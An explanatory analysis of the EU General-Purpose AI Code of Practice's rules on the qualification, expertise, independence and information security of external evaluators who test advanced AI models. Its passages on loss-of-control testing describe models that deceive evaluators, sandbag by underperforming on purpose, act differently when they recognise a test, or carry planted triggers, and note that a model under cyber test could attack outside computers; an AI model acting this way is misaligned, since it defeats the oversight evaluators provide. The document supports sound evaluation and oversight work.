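# Who may evaluate the most advanced AI models under the EU Code of Practice: qualification and independence of external evaluators

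## What the Code requires of external evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop AI models able to perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. A longer chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most advanced models. A provider that signs this chapter, called a Signatory, commits to letting external evaluators test such a model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. These evaluators must be qualified and independent of the provider.

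### Which companies the rules cover, and why they sign

The legal name for the most advanced models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. Their examples at the time were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also feared that the training threshold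 would take in hundreds of models within a few years, in which case demand for outside testing would far exceed what they had planned for.

The Act requires providers of these models, whether or not they sign the Code, to evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against cyber-attack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence, as the news site Arab48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Providers that sign the Code use it to show compliance to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

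The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, goes further. It sees a strong incentive to sign in the "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as proof of compliance. A Signatory gets a known route to compliance and probably less paperwork, but the AI Office can still find that it has broken the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta refused, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, and must show compliance by other means for any model in this class.

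### Outside evaluation as the default

The duty to use outside evaluators is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter and applies during the full risk assessment that a Signatory runs before placing a model on the market. The Signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every Signatory must include these four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or can be pushed into doing, are part of the analysis step.

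The Signatory must repeat the full assessment when it has grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, but it need not redo the parts that are still valid. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exemptions. These requirements do not cover the quick, often automated tests that a provider runs during development, and external evaluators do not have to take part in them.

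The full assessment normally requires outside evaluation in addition to the provider's own testing. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, since the outside evaluators must evaluate the model "with regards to the systemic risk" and have expertise in that risk. Expertise in testing for cyber offence does not qualify a team to evaluate biological weapons risk, so a Signatory may well need several evaluators for one model.

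Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use it, the Signatory must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk;
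- nothing known about the new model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would suggest a material increase in risk.

A smaller, cheaper variant of a model that has already gone through the full process would most naturally qualify. A new flagship that is clearly better than its predecessor at hacking tasks would not qualify for cyber offence, though it might still qualify for manipulation.

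The Signatory must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under the Code, a Signatory that developed the model counts as knowing it well. The model must also have either completed the full process, with a report to the AI Office, or been on the market before the Code appeared. A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference model even if no outsider ever tested it. By late 2026 this gap matters mostly for weaker models, since new flagships outperform anything from that period. If a reference model loses its status, the Signatory has six months to find another or carry out the steps it had skipped.

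Under the other exception, a Signatory may proceed without external evaluators if it searched early (for instance, through a public call open for 20 business days), promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint any with adequate qualifications and independence. Because the condition is a failure to appoint rather than a failure to find, a Signatory that found a suitable evaluator but could not agree terms might also claim the exception. However, the Code's rule that its provisions serve the assessment of systemic risk weighs against such a generous reading.

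A Signatory that uses the exception must count the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code already requires a safety margin that allows for weak assessments. The drafters did not specify how large this allowance must be, so a Signatory could in principle add a sentence about uncertainty and change nothing else.

In either case, the Signatory must explain its decision in its Model Report, the safety and security report it gives the AI Office for each model. The AI Office normally receives this report by the day the model goes on the market, but may in some cases receive the full version up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not approve evaluators or exceptions in advance, so it is likely to learn of a poor choice when the model is already available to the public.

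When a Signatory appoints external evaluators, Appendix 3 holds their work to the same standard as that of internal teams. Their results must be valid and reproducible, and they must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to bring out the model's abilities. The Signatory must give them the resources to do this, including adequate access to the model and, where appropriate, to its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also provide information such as earlier test results, computing power, engineering support and enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. The Signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Small and medium-sized providers may ask the AI Office for help.

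Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers monitoring after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model under this measure. They choose the evaluators by criteria that they write and publish themselves, and the qualification list in Appendix 3.5 does not formally apply to these evaluators.

### Qualification and independence as separate tests

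Appendix 3.5 sets three conditions for an evaluator to be adequately qualified. It must have significant expertise in the risk at issue, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must have appropriate internal and external information security protocols. And it must have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any. An evaluator has to build up its expertise and security beforehand, but it can agree to confidentiality when it signs the contract. The Code also gives indicative qualifications for the Signatory's model evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field.

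Independence is not one of the three, but the phrase "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" requires it, because the glossary defines "independent external" and a recital makes the glossary's definitions binding wherever the terms occur. The evaluator, which may be a person or an organisation, must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory or on its subsidiaries or associates. It must also be free from the Signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, with contractual safeguards and a policy on conflicts of interest to secure this.

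An evaluator must therefore be both qualified and independent. A university biologist with no ties to any AI company would be independent, but would not qualify if she had never run a model evaluation. A provider's former testing team, now a subsidiary, would not be independent, even if it had the necessary skills and security.

The separation of qualification from independence affects what the AI Office receives. A Signatory must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report "based on the qualification criteria". Read literally, this means the three criteria in Appendix 3.5, and the reporting rules do not require a matching account of independence. The duty to be independent still applies in full, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence. But a Signatory that reports only what the text expressly requires could omit the facts about ownership and money on which independence depends,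 so a careful Signatory will document both qualification and independence.

### How the wording changed between drafts

The text took about eight months to settle. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and attributes it to independent experts appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the process. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, in *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, the governance measures in that draft included independent expert assessments of systemic risks and of the adequacy of safeguards, "e.g. by the AI Office or third-party evaluators", so the regulator itself could be the outside expert.

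A second draft followed in December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The third draft's systemic-risk part had 16 Commitments (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The trade association techUK (2025) highlighted the need for companies releasing systemic-risk models to have independent external experts evaluate them.

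Some technology trade bodies criticised that requirement, saying that "serious issues remain" and naming "burdensome" external risk assessments among them, alongside copyright and transparency, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. By contrast, interface, a European think tank on technology policy, called for third-party assessment by default in a position statement issued during the final drafting round. It wanted an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Part of its reasoning was that few evaluation organisations existed and new ones would enter the market only if they could count on demand. It also wanted the AI Office to build up a trusted pool of assessors through active oversight and a clear accreditation scheme, in which an authorised body formally confirms that an assessor is competent.

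The final text includes much of what interface asked for on the first point. External evaluation is the default, and the 20 business days for finding an evaluator match the four weeks interface proposed. But the Code gives this period as an example of a sufficient search, not a fixed minimum, and its exception for similarly safe models goes beyond what interface proposed. The chapter does not include an accreditation scheme.

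The final version also narrowed the external evaluators' task in a way that industry could welcome. They carry out model evaluations, which can include testing whether safeguards hold up under attack, but the provider estimates the overall risk and decides whether to release the model. In the first draft, their task was to assess "systemic risks and the adequacy of mitigations". The number of Commitments for these models fell from 16 to 10, and none of the 10 is specifically about external evaluation; the duty on Signatories comes from Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3. The trade bodies' complaints may have led to the narrowing, but the drafters were also shortening the text generally, and the wording of the drafts does not show which was responsible.

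The Code contains little detail on its tests for external evaluators. Someone has to decide what counts as "significant" expertise or "appropriate" protocols. The chairs seem to have expected this, since they ask the AI Office, in the statement on the Future of Life Institute page, to continuously complement the Code with guidance on how to comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) sets out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Providers that ignore a request for information or answer it incorrectly can be fined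 up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

The evaluators a Signatory appoints under the Code are separate from the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act. That article, which Better Regulation reproduces, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's experts work on its behalf and must meet criteria in Article 68. Meeting those criteria would not prove that someone qualifies under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, or vice versa.

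On 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and in one set it asked providers about model safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external model evaluations, according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Executive Vice-President, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

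A separate set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, but it seems to have confused the two sets. So the number of providers that have had to account for their evaluators is unknown. A request does not imply a breach, and no finding on any provider's choice of evaluator has become public.

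Martino Lena argues that access to documents will not be enough, because the AI Office judges compliance against definitions that come partly from the providers' criteria and know-how. This problem arises in Appendix 3.5, where the provider is the first to judge whether an evaluator's expertise is "significant". Without a shared measure, the AI Office can only compare that judgement with its own.

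### The AI Office's workshop report and its legal weight

The AI Office began work on such a measure before its enforcement powers took effect. On 12 June 2026 it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators should have when providers engage them under the Code. It chose participants for their record of evaluating systemic risks or writing about them, and said the workshop would not cover the experts the Commission itself appoints.

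The workshop took place on the planned date, with experts from 19 of the 20 organisations the AI Office had selected, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office presented a proposal as part of a plan to develop a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants reacted positively on the whole but had questions and some concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring, as well as criteria for scoring financial and management independence. Many of them presumably work for organisations that the system would score, so they knew the practical difficulties and also had a stake in how strict the scoring would be.

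The AI Office published its written report on 21 October 2026. The office classed it as an event report and described the contents as its current views, which may change as the field develops. The report is therefore not binding law and does not amend the Code. A Signatory that departs from it does not break the AI Act for that reason alone.

The AI Office's workshop report still carries some weight. In one of the Code's recitals, Signatories recognise that the safety chapter must be read "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". It is debatable whether a workshop report counts as such guidance. The AI Office used it to set out its position, but reserved the right to change its mind and chose a less formal format than guidelines. More practically, the office that wrote the report also reads the Model Reports and sends the requests for information. A provider whose evaluator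 scores badly by the report's criteria should expect questions and have its reasons ready.

No binding rules or draft guidelines on external evaluators appear to have followed by the end of November 2026. The AI Office has so far tended to explain how it interprets the Code through reports. A report of 3 August covered a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the signing companies discuss how to apply the Code. It dealt with monitoring after release and with web crawlers, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, interprets the Commitment on who inside a provider is responsible for risk. Neither report addresses who may evaluate a model externally.

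On 27 November the AI Office published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for another workshop, to be held online in January 2027. Its subject is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. In the call, the AI Office refers to the July criteria as the "baseline" and asks what else embedded evaluators should have to show. This suggests that it means to keep those criteria and build on them. It also asks who could grade evaluators, and mentions itself as only one possibility.

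## Judging an evaluator's expertise

Under Appendix 3.5, an external evaluator must have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". Domain expertise is knowledge of the harm itself, such as how a pathogen spreads or how an intruder moves through a company's network. Evaluation skill is the ability to get trustworthy measurements from an AI model, which involves writing the software that lets it use tools, running enough attempts, and noticing when an apparent failure came from a bug. People with one often lack the other, so whoever appoints the evaluator needs evidence of both for each risk the evaluator will cover.

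The Code does not define "significant". Since Signatories must interpret its provisions in the light of their purpose, the sensible reading is that expertise is significant if it is enough to produce results of the quality Appendix 3 requires for the model being evaluated. Evaluators then need more expertise as models become more capable. A team that could find the limits of a 2024 model's hacking ability may be unable to tell whether a much stronger model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it had too little time.

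### Credentials of people, teams and organisations

The Code's list of credentials is in Appendix 3.4, which deals with the teams that run model evaluations. Samwald and colleagues give three "indicative qualifications":

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is also peer-reviewed or widely used;
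- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, where the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with transferable knowledge.

Each item can count as evidence of technical expertise, domain knowledge, or both. "Indicative" means that a team can be good enough without any of these items, and that having one does not prove that it is.

It is not entirely clear whether the list applies to external evaluators. The reporting rules link Appendix 3.4 to internal teams and Appendix 3.5 to external evaluators. But external evaluators must follow the whole of Appendix 3 in their work, and Appendix 3.4 mentions them when it deals with staffing. A provider can reasonably use the list as a starting point, but meeting it is not enough, because Appendix 3.5 requires experience in evaluating models, and someone can hold a PhD or have worked for three years in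 a relevant field without ever having evaluated one.

Appendix 3.4 requires the team to combine technical expertise with domain knowledge. The AI Office's June call for participants concerned requirements for organisations, although an individual can also be an evaluator. Under the most workable reading, individuals hold credentials such as a PhD or three years of work experience, the members of the team doing the work must together cover both kinds of expertise, and the organisation vouches for procedures that stay in place when employees leave. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, takes a similar approach in *Expected AI Expertise for External Assessors*, which says that one assessor might not have every attribute on its list, but the team as a whole should.

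A provider should judge an evaluator's expertise by its team rather than its reputation. If the three people behind a well-known biological evaluation have left, their former employer may no longer have the skill. The provider should therefore ask for the names of the people who will do the work and what each of them did in earlier projects, and should get notice if any of them is replaced. The Code lets a Signatory accept an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, but contains no similar permission for expertise.

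### What competence looks like for each risk

Since the Code ties expertise to "the systemic risk", a general reputation for testing AI is not enough. The AI Office has similarly split its own €9.08 million tender for technical assistance with monitoring general-purpose models into six lots (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). In an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations across the main risk areas, each with "deep relevant technical expertise" (*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026)).

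Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are four different subjects, and expertise in viruses transfers badly to reactor fuel. In each subject, the main question is how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it. Good evidence of an evaluator's competence would be a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. The study should be designed by people who know which steps stop would-be attackers. If the hard part is hands-on laboratory technique, a model's perfect score on textbook questions is weak evidence that it would help an attacker. An evaluator should also have worked with a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for ignorance. A PhD is the credential most likely to mislead here. A doctorate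 in virology is real domain expertise, but it involves no practice in measuring what a chatbot contributes, and it covers at most one of the four subjects.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model being tested for this may deceive its evaluators. The Code requires them to minimise that risk, including the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms. Competent evaluators can show cases in which they caught a model behaving differently when it appeared to recognise a test. They can explain how they separate what a model is able to do from what it tends to do, and they have worked with its written reasoning and internal activations as well as its answers. Few people have three years of experience in this young field, so the exception for new fields matters most for this risk. Someone may have published many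 papers about AI risk and understand the danger very well without ever having run an experiment. That record could earn them a place at the AI Office's July workshop, but it would not satisfy Appendix 3.5.

Years of penetration testing, the work of breaking into clients' systems with their permission, are valuable experience for evaluating cyber offence but can be a misleading sign of an evaluator's expertise. A penetration tester knows what an attack requires but may not know how to build the software that lets a model run commands, keep track of a long operation and recover from mistakes. Without that software, the model will look far weaker than it is. Better evidence would be earlier evaluations in which the team solved its own tasks by hand, to show that they were solvable, and then got a model to solve them in a realistic simulated network.

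In this field, the duty to try as hard as the relevant attackers would can be hard to meet. When discussing the security of providers' own systems, the drafters describe a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means three months, that is around 600 person-days of work. A team of three working for the Code's example period of 20 business days has 60. Nobody should expect an evaluator to close that gap by skill alone, but a competent one will mention it in its findings.

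Evidence about harmful manipulation has to come mostly from experiments on people. The Code's description of the risk emphasises conversations over several turns, personal targeting, and people who do not realise they are being influenced. A qualified team will have run controlled studies that measured changes in belief or behaviour, with ethical approval and enough participants to detect a modest effect. It will also know that persuading volunteers in a paid study is different from persuading voters. Appendix 3.4 lists a widely used evaluation method as a credential, but this can be misleading for manipulation, because a popular test in which other models rate the persuasiveness of single messages may measure none of the features that make the risk systemic.

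Evaluators' competence is hardest to establish for manipulation. During the drafting, one industry submission argued that manipulation is especially difficult to measure in a model itself because it depends so heavily on how a finished product uses the model. The submission asked the drafters to take manipulation off the mandatory list, but they kept it. An evaluator that takes the difficulty seriously will specify the kind of product it simulated and how far its results would apply to other products.

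### How weak expertise shows in the results

The most damaging fault is failure to draw out a model's full ability, known as under-elicitation. The techniques that prevent it include giving the model more computing time, better tools, repeated attempts, reworked prompts and additional training on the task. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about models that were current in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using such techniques. Anthropic, for example, analysed failed attempts at weapons-related tasks to improve its prompts. The institute found no mention of any such technique for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A company may do more than it publishes, but an evaluator working for a provider that has published nothing on these techniques has no baseline to copy and needs its own method.

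Small samples have a similar effect. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) of seeing no success and concluding that the model cannot do the task. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A careful evaluator who saw ten failures would report that the true success rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 26%. The choice of score also matters. For some hacking challenges, OpenAI reported "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. The model in this example would score 10% on single attempts and 72% on pass@12, and the second figure is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can try again.

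Another sign of expertise is whether an evaluator reads the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did during a test. An evaluator who looks only at the final scores will miss runs in which a tool crashed, or in which the model refused and the software recorded the refusal as an inability. The Code addresses this by requiring money and engineering support for finding bugs and refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Transcripts can also reveal errors that raise scores, for instance when a model finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove.

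Results that nobody can reproduce are the last of these signs and often the easiest to check. Another team with the same data, code and settings should get consistent results. No one can try to reproduce the results if the evaluator did not record which model version it tested or which prompts it used.

Most of these faults make a model look safer than it is. A provider has little commercial reason to question a reassuring result, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or the test failed to detect it.

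Poor results can also reflect limited access to the model rather than a lack of expertise. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites academic work which found that outside evaluators typically interact with a model only through the interface that ordinary customers use and cannot examine its internals, which significantly affects the rigour of their evaluations. Someone who judges an evaluator by its past reports should therefore check what access it had and whether it was open about the limits, because an honest account of a restricted test is better evidence of competence than a confident conclusion.

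Credentials predict these faults poorly because they mostly certify something else. A doctorate shows that its holder could complete a research project, perhaps before language models existed, and years of employment show only how long someone has worked. Peer-reviewed publications come closest to the skill in question, but peer reviewers often let basic omissions through. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts written by AI. More than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements. Those papers were not about systemic risk, so the figures do not apply directly, but the Code lists agreement between reviewers as one way to show that a result is valid.

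Still, credentials have some use. They are quick to check, and a team with no biologist is very unlikely to design a good biological evaluation. They work better for excluding candidates than for choosing among those who remain.

### Testing competence directly

A better test of a team's expertise is to have it evaluate a model whose abilities the examiner already knows. The Code does not require such a trial, but a provider, or a neutral body acting for several providers, could run one using methods the Code already lists.

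The simplest version of this test uses an older model that strong teams have studied thoroughly. The candidate gets full access for a fixed time, and the examiner compares its result with the best known result. A candidate that gets only a fraction of that result has under-elicited the model, whatever degrees its members hold. The tasks must be unpublished, or the candidate could look up the expected score.

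A harder version uses "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given an unwanted trait so they can study it. Such a model might write working attack code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The candidate has to find out that something is hidden. It should also examine an unmodified model, so that a team that flags every model does not pass. This kind of trial suits loss of control best, since it tests whether evaluators can detect deception. To check that a candidate reads transcripts, the examiner can provide several hundred with a few planted faults, such as a broken tool or a leaked answer, and count how many the candidate reports.

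An old model's capabilities are easier to elicit than a new one's, partly because its quirks are well known, so passing such a trial shows only a minimum level of skill. For manipulation, there is no reference model with a known effect on real voters. A provider that designs the trial alone can, even unintentionally, favour evaluators who work the way its own staff do. Trials also take time, and a small organisation might not take part if it had to sit a separate one for every provider. A shared trial would help, as would letting the result stand for a year or so. Laboratories already do something similar for accreditation when they analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows.

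Where a trial is impractical, the provider can inspect earlier work. It can ask for random transcripts from a finished evaluation, just as the Code requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that reports describe each evaluation separately, including the steps taken to draw out the model's abilities. It also regards uncertainty estimates as critical, so a past report without them is a bad sign.

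The EU has some experience with judging work this way. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the network peer-reviewed third-party assessments at a workshop in spring 2025. The Commission wanted the exercise to inform a legal act on how evaluators must conduct their tests, and said it planned no more such workshops. Peer review catches poor statistics and missing detail, but it is less good at revealing abilities that the evaluator never drew out, because the reviewers see only what the evaluator found. Hiring two evaluators for the same risk would help reveal those abilities, particularly if the evaluators publish where they disagree, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks.

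### Is it too early to set criteria?

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the industry submission that opposed listing manipulation, also objects to setting criteria for evaluators. The unsigned document is in the lobby register of the German parliament and takes the standpoint of model providers. It argues that no standards yet exist for measuring the readiness or quality of assessors, and that few outside experts can assess systemic risks. It warns that fixing norms before there is evidence of what matters could exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. It also argues that the PhD criterion reflects one kind of assessor, and that in large companies research teams may devise the tests while security engineers run them.

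Part of this is right. Nothing suggests that the drafters had data showing that people with a PhD or three years' experience run better evaluations. The final list allows for this because it is indicative and accepts equivalent engineering experience, though it is unknown whether this submission had any influence.

The author's main conclusion, that outside assessment should be optional because standards are immature, is much weaker. The author wanted it to be encouraged when a model poses additional risks, the provider lacks the expertise and it can find qualified outsiders. But the same lack of standards affects a provider's own teams, and the author also asked to remove the criteria for those teams. Under that proposal, all the evidence about a dangerous model could come from people whose competence nobody outside the company had an agreed way to judge. The shortage of experts is a better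 argument, but the exception for providers that search for qualified evaluators and find none already deals with it.

The 2024 paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* also started from the absence of standards but drew the opposite lesson, proposing four qualities for evaluations: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code's definition of rigour contains the first three. UK AISI has since presented guidance, agreed between institutes with expertise in the field, with specific recommendations for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable and improving the techniques that draw out a model's abilities. All of this concerns the quality of evaluations and does not certify evaluators. Yet a provider that can recognise a good evaluation can use past or trial work to judge who can produce one, which answers most of the objection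 without relying on degrees.

The AEF-1 standard, which the AI Evaluator Forum cites as an example of the conditions it wants companies to accept, fills less of this gap. The conditions in the Forum's letter are mainly about independence, access and openness, and an incompetent team could meet nearly all of them.

### What the AI Office proposes

The AI Office's planned scoring system covers expertise as well as independence. In its summary of the October workshop report, the European Commission expects evaluators to bring "domain expertise and the necessary evaluation skills", treating these as separate requirements, as Appendix 3.5 does.

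Scoring has an advantage over a yes-or-no judgement because "significant" is a matter of degree. But if the scores are added up, a team with three professors of microbiology and no experience of testing models might get a respectable total even though it fails Appendix 3.5. A provider that uses scores should therefore set a minimum for each kind of expertise and score evaluators separately for each risk.

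Any scoring system also has to account for work that evaluators cannot show. Some of the most experienced teams have done their best work under confidentiality agreements, and a score based only on publications would rank them below academics who have never worked with an unreleased model. In its November call for participants, the European Commission asks how assessors of expertise could take confidential work into account, and what role public qualification tiers could play for evaluators who work inside a provider. Confidential references from former clients could help, but those clients are AI companies, which may prefer evaluators who gave them little trouble. A trial on a model of known ability avoids this problem because candidates can demonstrate their skill without disclosing where they learned it.

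## Judging an evaluator's information security and confidentiality

A skilled team must also be safe to trust with a model the public has never used, so the other two conditions in Appendix 3.5 cover information security protocols and commercially confidential information.

Samwald and colleagues ask for "appropriate internal and external" protocols but do not define "appropriate" or explain how internal protocols differ from external ones. Internal protocols presumably govern the evaluator's own people and machines, including who may open which files, on which laptops, and what happens to people's access when they leave. External protocols would keep intruders out and govern exchanges with the provider, cloud hosts and subcontractors.

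The confidentiality condition covers only commercial information, and it applies only if the evaluator needs that information. It therefore gives a provider no ground for demanding a broad secrecy agreement from a team that tests a public model through its ordinary interface. The Code does not define commercial information. The nearest definition in EU law is that of a trade secret, which is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. Training methods and release plans clearly fit this definition, but a poor result on a safety test fits less well.

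Some evaluators also need a background check. The Code gives evaluators a right to adequate access "without prejudice to" the first point of Appendix 4.4, which has Signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that manage this access. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Evaluators who receive a copy or work inside the systems that control access should therefore expect a check, but the text does not require one for those who only send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers, because they cannot get at its parameters that way.

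Because the Signatory is responsible for these checks, it could use them to keep out people it finds inconvenient. It can avoid suspicion of this by having a specialist vetting firm run the checks and report only whether each person passed.

### What there is to protect

The most obvious risk is to the provider's secrets, above all the unreleased model. An outside organisation with a login can be the easiest way into a closely guarded model. In April 2026, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had accessed Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a limited group, through a vendor's systems. Anthropic's statement does not suggest that the vendor was an evaluator, but an evaluator with similar access would offer the same route.

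Test transcripts can also be hazardous, because they contain whatever the team drew out of the model about weapons. The test questions and any prompts that got past the model's safeguards are sensitive too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust their results. In its summary of this advice, UK AISI calls one exception "selective disclosure". Evaluators should withhold datasets on weapons and cyber-attacks and insights into defeating safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers and contaminate the data that later tests rely on.

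An evaluator's promise to protect commercial information does not cover this material, most of which is not a commercial secret of the provider. The evaluator's own protocols therefore have to cover it, while leaving enough on record for someone else to reproduce the results. The Code suggests that the evaluator can do both by giving test data and code securely to the AI Office instead of publishing them.

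Third, evaluators need to protect other people's computers. To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, evaluators give it tools and a simulated target. If the test environment has an open internet connection, the model may attack the computers of people who never agreed to take part.

It is debatable whether "information security protocols" covers containing a test, since information security usually means keeping secrets in and intruders out. But Samwald and colleagues count AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a provider and ask providers to run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A broad reading also fits the Code's purpose. Even on a narrow reading, an evaluator that cannot contain its own test would struggle to show the evaluation skill that Appendix 3.5 also requires.

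### What "appropriate" could mean at each level of access

The security measures in Appendix 4 apply to Signatories, not evaluators. They are still a sensible standard for evaluators, because an evaluator that protects a model less well than the provider does becomes the weak point in that model's security. An evaluator's security should therefore be proportionate to what it holds.

| Access | What could go wrong | What "appropriate" could mean |
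| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary programming interface to a released model | Test questions or dangerous answers leak | Strong logins, up-to-date software, encrypted storage and a rule on who may see results |
| Interface to an unreleased model with its usual safeguards | A thief uses a stolen login, or a competitor learns what the model can do | Personal logins for a short list of people, a record of every session and a fixed end date |
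| Interface to a model with few or no safeguards | An intruder gains a model that refuses very little; many more outputs are hazardous | Separate machines, very few users, and strict limits on storing and copying outputs |
| Internal workings or a copy of the parameters | Someone steals the model itself | Encryption, a register of every copy, background checks and, where possible, work on the provider's own systems |

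How tightly a test is isolated should depend on what the model can do during the test, rather than on the level of access alone. A model with tools and a hacking task might attack someone's network even if the evaluator reaches it through an ordinary interface, whereas a model that only answers written questions about chemistry cannot, whatever safeguards it lacks.

For the most sensitive access, it can be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this allows stronger physical controls than remote work. They accept that on-site evaluators will also come across more of the developer's secrets, sometimes by accident. To limit this, they suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off the site and agreeing "cooling-off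 periods" in their contracts.

The provider shares responsibility for security with the evaluator. Under Appendix 3.4, a Signatory that gives evaluators deeper access must consider the risk to the model and take appropriate security measures for the evaluation. The Signatory should not reject an evaluator because of a risk that the Signatory could remove, for instance by hosting the test.

The AI Office's planned scoring system ought to cover security and confidentiality too, but the European Commission mentions neither in its summary of the October workshop report.

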